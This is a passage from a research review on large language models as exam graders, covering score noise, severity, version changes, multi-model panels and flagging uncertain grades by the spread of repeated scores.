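
| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Does averaging one model's runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 14,552 | 60.2% | No |
| Average severity of each model | 4,048 | 16.7% | No |
| Severity of a model on a particular topic | 245 | 1.0% | No |
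| Severity of a model on a particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | No |
| Differences between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | Yes |

The fourth row matters most for flags. A model may consistently mark one essay more generously than usual and another more harshly, for reasons that other models do not share. These reactions varied almost twice as much as scores did between runs, but they do not affect the spread of a single model's repeated scores.

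Averaging does make scores more repeatable. Sunkavalli measured this with a dependability coefficient,

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays on the same topic (13,716), $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs and $k$ is the number of runs. With the panel's average noise, the coefficient is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80, a common standard, with a single run, and the other three needed two. Severity appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that took 189 points off every essay would get the same coefficient as one that took off none.

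Averaging repeated scores hardly improved accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a root mean squared error of 243 points when its score was the average of three runs. If its noise was typical of the panel, the error would have been about 246 points with a single run and about 242 with infinitely many. Those 242 points would be the systematic error described in the previous section. Sunkavalli had also predicted that averaged scores would match the accuracy of a second trained rater, but on three of the four ASAP essay sets, even the most accurate model had a larger error than the one between the two raters.

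Sampling at temperature 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, and one model gave fully repeatable scores at temperature zero. Changing the temperature moved average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. An examiner could therefore remove most of the spread in some of these graders' scores by lowering the temperature, but their average marks would stay about as harsh.

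Correcting scores with human marks reduced error more than repeated scoring did. Subtracting each model's average error on 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error across the panel from 191 to 160 points, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. Sunkavalli had not registered this test in advance. The remaining error came partly from disagreements about particular essays, which a fixed correction cannot remove. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. The correction reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed.

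A fixed correction also assumes that a model is equally harsh on good and bad work. The models were harsher on better essays in two of the four ASAP sets, and harsher on worse essays in another.

The models could output at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring, and all of them ran on one commercial platform. Graders that write out their reasoning first may show different amounts of noise and severity.

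#### Changes of model version

Severity also changed when a provider released a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the same ENEM essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

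All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its average marks would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Repeated scoring would not reveal the drop, and the school could not have predicted its direction, because the two Sonnet updates moved marks in opposite directions.

Rescoring a fixed set of essays with both versions reveals the change. In simulations with the same data, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The test requires access to the old version, which is not guaranteed. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the account partway through the study.

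### Graders of student answers

In *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) found one of the widest gaps between repeatability and accuracy. They used ChatGPT to grade 557 answers from 215 students on a postgraduate medical course about breathing machines. They submitted the answers in five separate sessions at temperature zero, with the human marker's rubrics. The paper calls the grader ChatGPT 4o but lists the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

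The average of the five sessions had a reliability of 0.93, according to the results (the abstract gives 0.87). Yet 63% of answers received an average grade more than one point from the human mark on a 10-point scale, a gap the authors considered too wide for a high-stakes exam. The model marked 1.34 points lower than the human on average, which alone exceeds that limit.

The figure of 0.93 is the reliability of the average over five sessions, and single sessions were less consistent. The variance between answers was 4.12, and the leftover variance, which reflects differences between sessions' scores for particular answers, was 1.67. The reliability is therefore 4.12/(4.12 + 1.67/5), or 0.93, for the average, but 4.12/(4.12 + 1.67), or 0.71, for a single session. The leftover variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is considerable on a 10-point scale. Unlike the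 scores from Tiwari's judges, this grader's scores varied enough that the spread could have served as a warning, but Jade and Yartsev did not test whether the answers with more spread were further from the human marks.

Noise still explains little of the disagreement. Averaging five sessions reduces the noise variance to 0.33, while the square of the average offset is 1.8. The model and the marker also ranked the answers differently. Even after allowing for the offset, their intraclass correlation was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest on checklist items, such as naming four ways to give oxygen, and lowest on items that required analysis or a judgement about evidence. A single expert supplied the human marks, so some of the gap may reflect that person's habits. The rubrics relied on expert knowledge, and Jade and Yartsev expect that rewriting them for a model would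 improve the results.

In a second medical study, *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, the most repeatable model, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the two closest to the human graders. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Sonnet's repeated marks agreed with each other at 0.93 and with the majority of the human graders at 0.88–0.90. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, listed as GPT-4o3, both had a repeatability of 0.85, but GPT-5 agreed with the human majority at only 0.77–0.79, compared with 0.82–0.89 for the other model.

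Repeatability and accuracy should be somewhat related, because noise limits how accurate a grader can be. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.71 allows a correlation of at most 0.84, and a reliability of 0.93 allows at most 0.96. A highly repeatable grader can still be inaccurate.

#### A handwritten geometry exam

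A test on handwritten exam answers gave more favourable results. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the June 2026 entrance exam for engineering students at UCLouvain in Belgium, using a grading application that Schaus developed. The model received an image of each answer and decided whether it met each criterion in the rubric. Ordinary software then added up the points.

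The model graded all 435 geometry papers four times, with 28 criteria and a maximum of 40 points. Two runs differed by an average of 0.578 points per paper, and about half of the papers (213) got the same total in all four runs. The model's scores differed from the human marks by about 1.9 points on average, more than three times the difference between runs. Averaging the four runs gave a difference of 1.87 points from the human marks, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for single runs.

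This grader was stable and fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.97 with the human marks, but most of its remaining disagreement with them was systematic. The difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, which implies a noise variance of $1.14^2/2 = 0.65$ in each run. In the run that Schaus and Ronval analysed most fully, the mean squared distance from the human marks was $2.49^2 = 6.2$, so noise made up about 10% of it. Another 20% came from the model's average mark being 1.10 points too low. The other 70% or so came from differences over particular papers that would remain after any number of runs.

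Some of those differences came from mistakes by the human graders. When Schaus and Ronval checked the papers with the largest gaps, they found several on which the model was right and a grader had clicked the wrong box, for example giving full marks to a blank answer. Students had reported most of the errors that lowered their marks, but not those that raised them. The check covered only a few extreme cases, so the share of the gap due to human error is unknown.

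The four runs agreed least on two criteria for an open-ended proof, where the model had to decide whether a written argument was sufficient. All four agreed on these criteria for 88.3% and 91.5% of papers, while agreement on criteria about equations, coordinates and numerical values was mostly above 96%. The runs also disagreed about whether the student had passed on 23 papers. Those papers averaged 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

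A rule that flagged every paper with a range above 2 points would have sent 56 of the 435 to a human. Schaus and Ronval do not report whether these papers also had the scores furthest from the human marks, so the experiment cannot show whether flagging them would have caught many errors.

### Agreement between different models

A second model may expose steady errors that repeating one model misses. *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026, *Educational and Psychological Measurement*) compared agreement between a model's repeated scores with agreement between models. It used models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families to score answers from a science test and from ASAP. Each model's repeated scores generally agreed almost perfectly at every temperature, but this agreement had no association with accuracy. Agreement between models was only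 moderate, but it had a strong positive association with accuracy. Taking a majority vote across the models also made the scores more accurate.

Part of this contrast may come from the narrow range of self-agreement in *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models*. Nearly all the values are close to 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with accuracy. The models also agreed more on items that were easier to score, so the relation with accuracy may largely reflect differences in difficulty between items. The relation would still be useful to a flagging system, which has to find the difficult cases.

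There is also a simple reason for agreement between models to track accuracy. Two models that both give the correct score must agree, while two models that are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong score. Suppose there are five possible scores, each model is right with probability $a$, and the models' errors are independent and fall evenly on the four wrong scores. The probability that they agree is

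$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{4}$$

Suppose two models grade with five possible scores, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong scores. They agree 81% of the time when each is right 90% of the time, and 40% of the time when each is right 60% of the time. Two runs of one model could agree 100% of the time in both cases.

Other experiments have found the same gap between a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with other graders. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four models rated how chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Each model's reliability over five runs was 0.92 to 0.98, but reliability across the four models was 0.78. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) describes earlier work on short answers marked out of 2 to 4 points. In that work, majority voting over five runs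 of one model improved agreement with human scores by less than 1%, which was not statistically significant. Combining five different models helped more, though their average weighted kappa was still at most 0.60.

Sunkavalli's variances show how much a panel can gain. With five runs of one randomly chosen model, the score of an ENEM essay varies around the average of all possible models with a variance of

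$$4{,}048 + 245 + 3{,}471 + \frac{1{,}877}{5} \approx 8{,}139$$

which is a standard deviation of 90 points. With one run from each of five models, all four terms are divided by five, and the standard deviation falls to 44 points. Both designs make five requests, although the prices of the models differ.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that models may rank answers similarly but differ in severity. A harsh model and a lenient one will then disagree about almost every answer, including those that both have ranked correctly. On the ENEM essays, differences in average severity contributed slightly more variance (4,048) than differences over particular essays (3,471). Subtracting each model's average score before measuring disagreement would remove the variance due to average severity and leave the variance that can single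 out an essay.

### Errors that models share

A panel can still be wrong together. Let the error of model $j$ on an answer be $c + d_j$ plus noise, where $c$ is the part that all models share and $d_j$ is specific to model $j$. If the $d_j$ vary independently around zero with variance $\tau^2$, the mean squared error of an average over $K$ models with $n$ runs each is

$$c^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

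More runs reduce only the last term, and more models reduce the last two. Neither reduces the shared error $c$, which does not affect the disagreement between models, just as one model's systematic error does not affect the spread of its runs.

Shared errors appear to be common. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, each model agreed closely with itself over three runs (average kappa 0.90). Kappa was 0.53 between different models, but only 0.22 between the models and the human evaluators. It was 0.32 among the humans, so their scores were a less consistent standard than in most of the other experiments. The pattern was similar in Tiwari's data, where the human scores were far more consistent. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but 0.34 or less with the human scores, and both models gave marks that were too high.

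Models may share errors because their developers trained them on similar text or in similar ways. Different models also use the same rubric, including any gaps in it. In Sunkavalli's study, all the models had the same instructions and the same limit on output length, which may be partly why they all graded severely.

On the ASAP essays, all eleven models marked more harshly than the trained raters on all four sets, so their average would still have been too low by about 19% of the scale. On the ENEM essays, eleven of the twelve models were harsher than the human marks, and the panel's average was 88 points too low. Adding another model of the same kind would do little to reduce either error, but a few dozen human-marked essays would reveal both.

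## Spread-based flags checked against human grades

To test whether a model's scores vary more on the answers it misgrades, several studies since 2024 have flagged answers by the spread of their repeated scores and compared both flagged and unflagged grades with human ones. The flagged grades were wrong more often than the rest. A reviewer with limited time will therefore find more errors by reading flagged answers than by reading a random sample.

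Unflagged grades can still contain most of the errors, even when flagged grades are wrong far more often than average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 grades are wrong, and 40 of those errors are among 100 flagged grades. Then 40% of the flagged grades are wrong, four times the overall rate, but 60 errors remain among the 900 unflagged grades. Such a flag can help an instructor with two spare hours choose which grades to check. But an exam office that wants to publish unflagged grades without reading them needs evidence that few of them are wrong, which is much harder to establish.

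### An entropy threshold on physics explanations

The physics study by Chen and Wan, from December 2024, gives enough detail to check both claims. With the entropy threshold of 0.4, a flag required at least two of GPT-4o's five runs to differ from the most common result. Chen and Wan conclude that reviewing 10–15% of the answers finds about 40% of the potentially incorrect grades, meaning those that differ from both human graders' grades. They report percentages for each question, which convert to these counts for the final version of each prompt:

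| Question | Answers | Errors | Flagged answers | Errors among the flagged | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water slides | 96 | 13 | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Ball and spring | 83 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Colliding boulders | 77 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 256 | 33 | 39 | 14 | 19 |

Flagged grades were clearly more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones (36% versus 9%). The 39 flagged answers contained 14 errors, while a random selection of 39 would have contained about five. But 19 of the 33 errors, or 58%, were not flagged. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few errors. The 95% interval for the share caught, 42%, runs from 27% to 59%.

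Eleven of the 19 missed errors had the same result in all five runs, so no entropy threshold could have found them. The other eight had one dissenting run. Of the 29 answers with exactly one dissenting run, 28% were misgraded, which is not far below the 36% among the flagged answers. Flagging every answer with any disagreement would have sent 68 answers (27%) to a human and caught 22 of the 33 errors. Chen and Wan thought the additional reading might not be worthwhile. That depends on how serious an error is, and the 29 extra answers were misgraded at about twice the overall rate. Even with this rule, the 6% of unanimous grades that were wrong would have gone undetected.

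Revising the grading instructions removed about as many errors as reviewing the flagged answers would have. On the question about a ball and a spring, some students left out the elastic energy at the end of the motion because it was zero there, and GPT-4o withheld the mark because a term was missing. It also looked for particular symbols when students had described the same quantity in words. Chen and Wan added a few sentences about these cases to the rubric, and the errors on that question fell from 16 to 7. They revised the boulder question's instructions similarly. With the original instructions, the two questions together had 36 errors in 160 answers, and reviewing the 32 flagged answers would have left 19. With the revised instructions, there were 20 errors before any review and 12 after a review of the 22 flagged answers.

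The gain may be smaller on new answers, because Chen and Wan wrote the additions after studying errors in the same answers they then regraded. The entropy threshold of 0.4 may also work less well on new answers, because they compared cut-offs only on these 256 answers.

### SURE on five programming assignments

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, which introduced SURE, tested its threshold on new questions. The answers came from a programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. Each answer was graded from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, using rubrics that listed deductions for specific faults. Three small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, each scored every answer 20 times. The three models' scores were also pooled to form a fourth automated grader, the ensemble.

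Three or four of the paper's authors also graded every answer independently. The reference grade was the score that most of them gave, and if two scores tied, either counted as correct. Any other score was an error, however small the difference.

Korthals and colleagues measured spread by certainty, the share of runs that gave the majority score. They used the first assignment, with 47 questions, to look for the certainty below which a human should regrade an answer. For each of 56 combinations of model and prompt settings, they chose the threshold with the highest $F_1$ score:

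$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of flagged errors, $FP$ the number of false flags and $FN$ the number of missed errors. The formula gives a missed error and an unnecessary review the same penalty, but many exam boards would not weight them equally. Most of the best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.85. Korthals and colleagues took the median, 0.7, and kept it fixed for the remaining four assignments, which had 83 questions. With 20 runs, this rule flags an answer only if at least seven runs differ from the majority.

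Flagged scores were more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones. On the first assignment, all 20 runs agreed on most of the correct scores, while the wrong scores were spread over lower levels of certainty. The later assignments showed the same pattern with more overlap, which led to more false flags and more missed errors. Statistical models of the data also found that certainty predicted whether a score was correct.

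#### Grades before and after regrading

To estimate the effect of human review, Korthals and colleagues replaced each flagged score with the score of a randomly chosen human grader. They then calculated assignment grades on the Dutch 10-point scale and counted how many fell within the range of grades the human graders would have given the same student. In each cell below, the first figure is based on the models' majority scores alone and the second on the scores after regrading.

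| Assignment | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5-nano | gpt-oss-20b | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thresholds tuned here) | 9% → 61% | 48% → 61% | 52% → 74% | 46% → 74% |
| 2 | 9% → 42% | 47% → 73% | 58% → 76% | 56% → 91% |
| 3 | 15% → 72% | 13% → 50% | 33% → 52% | 26% → 89% |
| 4 | 2% → 20% | 35% → 74% | 48% → 61% | 54% → 91% |
| 5 | 11% → 54% | 48% → 70% | 76% → 80% | 48% → 85% |

Regrading helped in all twenty cases, but the results varied widely. With gpt-4.1-nano, only 20% of the grades on assignment 4 were in the human range even after review. With the fixed threshold, the ensemble did best on every assignment.

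The ensemble also needed the most human work. Korthals and colleagues report the graders' time instead of the number of flagged answers. One grader needed about 12 hours to mark assignments 2 to 5 in full. Marking only the flagged answers would have taken 18% of that time with gpt-oss-20b, 29% with gpt-5-nano, 50% with gpt-4.1-nano and 54% with the ensemble. On the first assignment, with a threshold tuned for that assignment, the ensemble's flagged answers would have taken the same grader 12% of the full marking time.

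In one regression, gpt-4.1-nano gave the correct score for individual answers on the first assignment an estimated 80% of the time with a single run, 83% with the majority score from 20 runs and 95% after regrading. The size of this gain is uncertain because a second regression in the same paper, for almost the same setting, gave an estimate of only 68% after regrading. The stronger models gained less from regrading because they made fewer errors to begin with.

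#### How accurate were the unflagged scores?

The improvement after regrading is weaker evidence for the flags than it looks. The replacement scores came from the same graders whose scores defined the reference grades, so replacing the scores of randomly chosen answers would also have raised accuracy. The study did not compare flagged answers with randomly chosen ones. The graders also scored each answer without knowing that a model had flagged it, whereas a reviewer who sees the model's score may be inclined to accept it.

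A better test of clearance is the accuracy of the scores that nobody replaced. The paper does not give this directly, but it can be estimated. If a share $f$ of the answers went to humans, who were right with probability $h$, and the unflagged scores were right with probability $u$, the overall accuracy is

$$A = f h + (1-f)\,u$$

On assignments 2 to 5, the estimated accuracy after regrading was 93% for the ensemble, 89% for gpt-oss-20b, 87% for gpt-5-nano and 78% for gpt-4.1-nano. The human graders were between 91% and 95% accurate. Taking 93% for $h$ and the shares of marking time above for $f$, the unflagged scores would have been correct about:

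- 93% of the time with the ensemble,
- 88% with gpt-oss-20b,
- 85% with gpt-5-nano,
- 63% with gpt-4.1-nano.

These figures are rough because marking time is not the same as the number of answers. Humans may also be less accurate on flagged answers, in which case the unflagged scores were more accurate than estimated here. But the difference between the ensemble and gpt-4.1-nano is too large to dismiss. The ensemble's unflagged scores were about as accurate as a human grader's, which is the most encouraging evidence in any of these studies that unflagged scores can be cleared. With gpt-4.1-nano, a human would have spent half the usual marking time on the flagged answers, and perhaps a third of the remaining scores would still have been wrong.

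#### Marks that stayed too low

The models tended to mark too harshly. Taking the majority score from 20 runs reduced this underscoring compared with a single run but did not remove it, which is expected if much of the harshness was systematic. On assignment 4, the ensemble's majority scores put one student's grade 3.2 points below the human range on the 10-point scale. Each of the assignment's eight questions was worth 1.25 grade points, so the gap was equivalent to more than two full answers.

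After regrading, the largest deviation on any of the four later assignments was 0.4 grade points for the ensemble and between 1.4 and 1.9 points for the individual models. The individual models' average scores were still too low by 0.027 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly a quarter to half a grade point, while the ensemble's average was only 0.007 too low. One of the human graders was 0.039 below the reference grades, so some of the models were no harsher than a strict human.

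The rubric's wording caused some of the harshness. In an earlier study of the same course, one rubric deducted a full point if a student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0, and 45% of the scores for the question were wrong. Korthals and colleagues rewrote the rubric to accept any explanation of the idea, and the share of wrong scores fell to 14%. The two figures come from different models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

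### Models that repeat the same score

A flag based on spread works only if scores vary between runs. If a model gave the same score in all 20 runs on every answer, every answer would have a certainty of 100%. As Korthals and colleagues point out, the certainty estimate would be meaningless, because an easy answer would have the same certainty as one that needed review. Every threshold would flag either all the answers or none of them, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

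They therefore tried to make the runs more diverse. On the first assignment, they tested 48 combinations of settings, which took more than two million requests. In some combinations, they changed the order of the rubric's criteria for each run. In others, they prompted the model to act as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy grader, with five runs for each persona, or used prompts in six languages. They also varied the temperature and "top-p", a setting that restricts the random draw to the most probable tokens.

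Few of these changes helped. Reordering the rubric and adding personas made no clear difference to accuracy. Using several languages lowered accuracy, especially for gpt-4.1-nano and when the score came from a single run. Raising top-p from 0.1 to 1 improved gpt-4.1-nano's results, but only when Korthals and colleagues combined its 20 scores. Pooling different models was the other change that helped.

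Extra variation makes spread more informative only if it is greater on answers that the model grades wrongly. Personas may add so little because a lenient one raises marks and a strict one lowers them on all answers, so the runs disagree more without better indicating which grades are wrong.

#### A stronger model and two weaker ones

In a later analysis, Korthals and colleagues used gpt-5 and two other models, scoring each answer in assignments 2 to 5 seven times per model. The threshold stayed at 0.7, so three dissenting runs out of seven were enough for a flag. This time they compared grades for the whole course:

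| Grader | In human range, single run | In human range, majority | In human range, after regrading | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 74% | 78% | 87% | about 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 17% | 39% | about 85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0% | 0% | 13% | about 50% |
| All three pooled | – | 24% | 96% | about 40% |

A small number of flags can mean that a grader makes few errors, or that it makes many and repeats them. Llama's flags would have saved about 85% of the marking time, close to gpt-5's 93%, but after regrading, only 39% of Llama's course grades were in the human range, compared with 87% of gpt-5's.

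Flagging also did little for gpt-5, because its scores were very consistent whether or not they matched the human ones. Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models like gpt-5 might make human review unnecessary. Support for this comes from how close most of its grades already were to the human range, rather than from flagging. After regrading, 6 of the 46 students still had course grades outside the human range, by up to 0.5 points.

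Pooling gpt-5 with two much weaker models made the majority scores worse, but it produced the best grades after human review. The weaker models often disagreed with gpt-5, and some of those disagreements probably exposed errors that gpt-5 repeated in all seven runs. The disagreements also triggered human review that took about 60% of the full marking time, and that much review would have fixed many errors anyway. The study can't separate these two effects.

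Stronger models may also repeat their answers more often in other tasks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), eight models answered questions from the US law school admission test five times each. On an official test of 77 questions, the six larger models gave the same answer in all five runs on 92–97% of the questions, while two small models did so on 22% and 38%. When one of the best models missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. This fits the pattern *Too Consistent to Detect* found in question answering, though neither study tested grading.

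### Accuracy against the share of answers kept

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model released in 2024, to grade answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of school science answers with expert labels. They measured confidence by how many of ten runs agreed on a label, rather than by a percentage the model stated. If enough runs agreed, the system kept the label. Otherwise, it sent the answer to a human. They tried a series of agreement thresholds and measured how accurate the kept grades were at each one.

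Deng and colleagues raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%. With ten runs, the lowest setting requires six matching labels, and the highest requires all ten. When the model chose only between "correct" and "incorrect", accuracy on the answers kept rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers kept fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. With five labels, including "partially correct" and "contradictory", accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share kept fell from 92.8% to 54%.

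Multiplying these percentages shows what the stricter threshold does to 1,000 answers:

| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kept if at least six runs agree | 982, of which 222 wrong | 928, of which 378 wrong |
| Kept only if all ten agree | 856, of which 162 wrong | 540, of which 194 wrong |
| Additional answers sent to a human | 126, of which 60 wrong | 388, of which 184 wrong |

With two labels, the flags were useful. The 126 flagged answers contained 60 errors, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 28. With five labels, the flags were barely better than chance. The 388 flagged answers contained 184 errors, compared with about 158 expected in a random selection. The curve rises in both cases, so a rising curve alone doesn't mean that a threshold is efficient.

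At Deng and colleagues' strictest setting, only unanimous grades went unflagged, yet 19% of those two-label grades and 36% of those five-label grades were wrong. In Chen and Wan's study, only 6% of the unanimous grades were potentially incorrect. The difference may partly reflect how each study defined an error. Chen and Wan counted a grade as wrong only if it differed from both humans, while Deng and colleagues compared each label with a single expert label. The models and questions also differed.

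Some of the errors Deng and colleagues describe look systematic. With five labels, Qwen was more lenient than the experts, often labelling partially correct answers as correct and irrelevant answers as partially correct.

### Filters on whole exams

In an early trial, *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used the standard deviation of repeated AI scores to decide which work a machine could grade. It compared four ways of processing the handwriting and measured how well the AI's scores agreed with teaching assistants' marks when the system accepted all scores, only those with a standard deviation below three points, or only those below one point. Stricter limits improved agreement for three of the four methods. For the two best methods, when the limit left half of the exams to the AI, its marks explained about 70% of the variation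 in the human marks ($R^2 \approx 0.7$). The researchers considered this unacceptable for high-stakes exams, even though it excluded the half with noisier scores, which had gone to humans.

*What a difference two years make* (2026) looks back at another filter from the same trial, which accepted or rejected each student's exam as a whole. An exam passed if its standard deviations added up to less than 10 points and its AI total was above one point. The filter accepted 212 of 252 exams. It required a minimum total because very low scores often meant that the system had failed to transcribe the handwriting. An unreadable page can score close to zero in every run, with almost no spread, so a limit on standard deviation alone might have accepted it.

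However, the minimum total catches only the most extreme failures. If the transcription turns a 7 into a 1 and all the repeated gradings read the same transcript, the student may lose the same marks each time. The 2026 paper notes that such repeated errors could still produce a small spread, so repeatability was not enough to show that a score was correct. Because the filter adds up the standard deviations, an exam with one very unstable question can also pass if the scores on the other questions are stable.

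Flags based on signals other than spread also miss errors. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) tested flags based on the grader's rating of its own confidence, using physics olympiad papers and other exams. In one exam, question parts graded with high confidence differed from the official scores by 6.0% on average, compared with 17.0% for parts graded with medium or low confidence. In another olympiad exam, 1,724 of the 1,898 parts had high confidence and no review flag. Accepting all of these would have let through 87 scores (5%) that were more than one point off. The paper recommends using the flags to decide what examiners look at first and leaving the final decision to the examiners.

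### No common cut-off

None of these trials produced a cut-off that a school could adopt as is. No published study appears to have calculated variance, range and an anomaly score for the same answers and checked a threshold for each against human grades. Chen and Wan used entropy, Deng and colleagues used agreement, and the 2024 handwriting trial used standard deviation, each with different questions and models, so their thresholds can't be compared directly. A better result in one study could come from the measure, the grader or the exam.

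Korthals and colleagues compared certainty, the Simpson index and the average distance of the runs from the majority score on the same answers. The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares of each score, so it depends on how the runs outside the majority are divided among the other scores. All three measures predicted whether a score was correct, but adding the other two to certainty did not improve the predictions enough to justify a more complex model. The measures were highly correlated, perhaps because the answers could receive only five different scores. On a finer scale, two sets of runs could have the same certainty but very different distances from the majority score, so the choice of measure might matter more.

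## Which measure of disagreement ranks errors best

With only a few runs per answer, a formula has little to work with. On a scale from 0 to 3, five runs can divide their scores in just six ways. Four common measures give these patterns the following values:

| How the five runs split | Normalised entropy | 1 − majority share | 1 − gap between the top two shares | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
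| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4 |

On a yes/no criterion, only the first three patterns can occur. Entropy, the majority share, the gap and variance all rank these in the same order, so they must have the same AUROC. With more possible scores, the measures can rank split votes differently. For example, a 3–1–1 split shows more disagreement than a 3–2 split by entropy, but less by the gap. None of the measures can detect an error when all the scores agree.

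### Counting scores or comparing reasons

In their February 2026 benchmark, Li and colleagues tested these four measures and ten others that compare the reasons a model writes for its scores. They used 14 questions from subjects such as essay writing, chemistry, earth science and mathematics teaching, scored from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, and 14 models ranging from the small Stable LM 2 to GPT-5. Each model graded 60 to 150 answers per question, five times each, with three styles of prompt. The first style asked for a score directly, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and the third also supplied two example answers for each score level.

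To compare written reasons, the software calculates how similar each pair of the five texts is. It can count the words they share, compare numerical representations of their meaning, or use another model to estimate whether one text implies the other. It then summarises the ten similarities, for instance by averaging them. Unlike a count of scores, this can reveal differences between runs that gave the same score. For example, five runs might all award 2 points out of 3, but three deduct the point for a missing unit and two for a wrong sign.

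Li and colleagues ranked the 14 measures within each combination of question, model and prompt and then averaged the ranks. If no measure were better than another, each would average 7.5.

| Measure | Average rank by AUROC | Average rank when the size of the error counts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the scores | 4.71 | 5.44 |
| 1 − majority share | 4.82 | 5.50 |
| 1 − gap between the top two shares | 5.20 | 5.67 |
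| Distinct scores | 5.86 | 6.55 |
| Average word overlap of the reasons (best of the ten) | 6.97 | 6.69 |
| Entropy over groups of reasons with the same meaning (worst of the ten) | 9.95 | 9.70 |

Entropy ranked first, but only about a tenth of a rank ahead of the simple majority share. The last column uses an index that is higher when a measure gives larger errors higher warning values. Measures based on score counts had less of an advantage on this index, perhaps because they ignore how far apart the scores are.

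The benchmark's overall comparison gives only average ranks, which do not show how well any measure detects errors. The top-ranked measure could have an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.85. The comparison also leaves out variance and range, so it cannot show whether entropy is better than either.

The ranking varied most from question to question, less between models and least between prompts. On two public datasets, the ASAP essays and a collection of short answers, counting scores worked better for the weakest grader, Stable LM 2, while comparing reasons worked better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's more coherent and informative reasons. A strong model's scores probably also vary less, so counting them would reveal little disagreement. Li and colleagues recommend counting scores when a model grades poorly and comparing reasons once it grades well enough.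 A school would need human grades to know how well its model grades.

Average word overlap gave the steadiest ranking of answers as the number of runs rose from two to five, with entropy close behind. The steadiness of each measure depended mainly on the model, so a school that changes models would also have to recheck which measures are steady.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among five runs with two warning signals that need only one run. Self-reported confidence was a number from 1 to 10 that the model gave along with its verdict. Token probability was the probability that the model assigned to "yes" or "no" when it wrote the verdict. Seven open models, with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, judged whether answers satisfied rubric items. The answers came from SciEntsBank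 and Beetle, two sets of short science answers, and from RiceChem, a set of long chemistry answers.

The study's main result is about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Among grades with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of grades with similar confidence. It was 0.166 for self-reported confidence, 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Agreement's error was 38% higher than that of self-reported confidence, and agreement cost five times as much.

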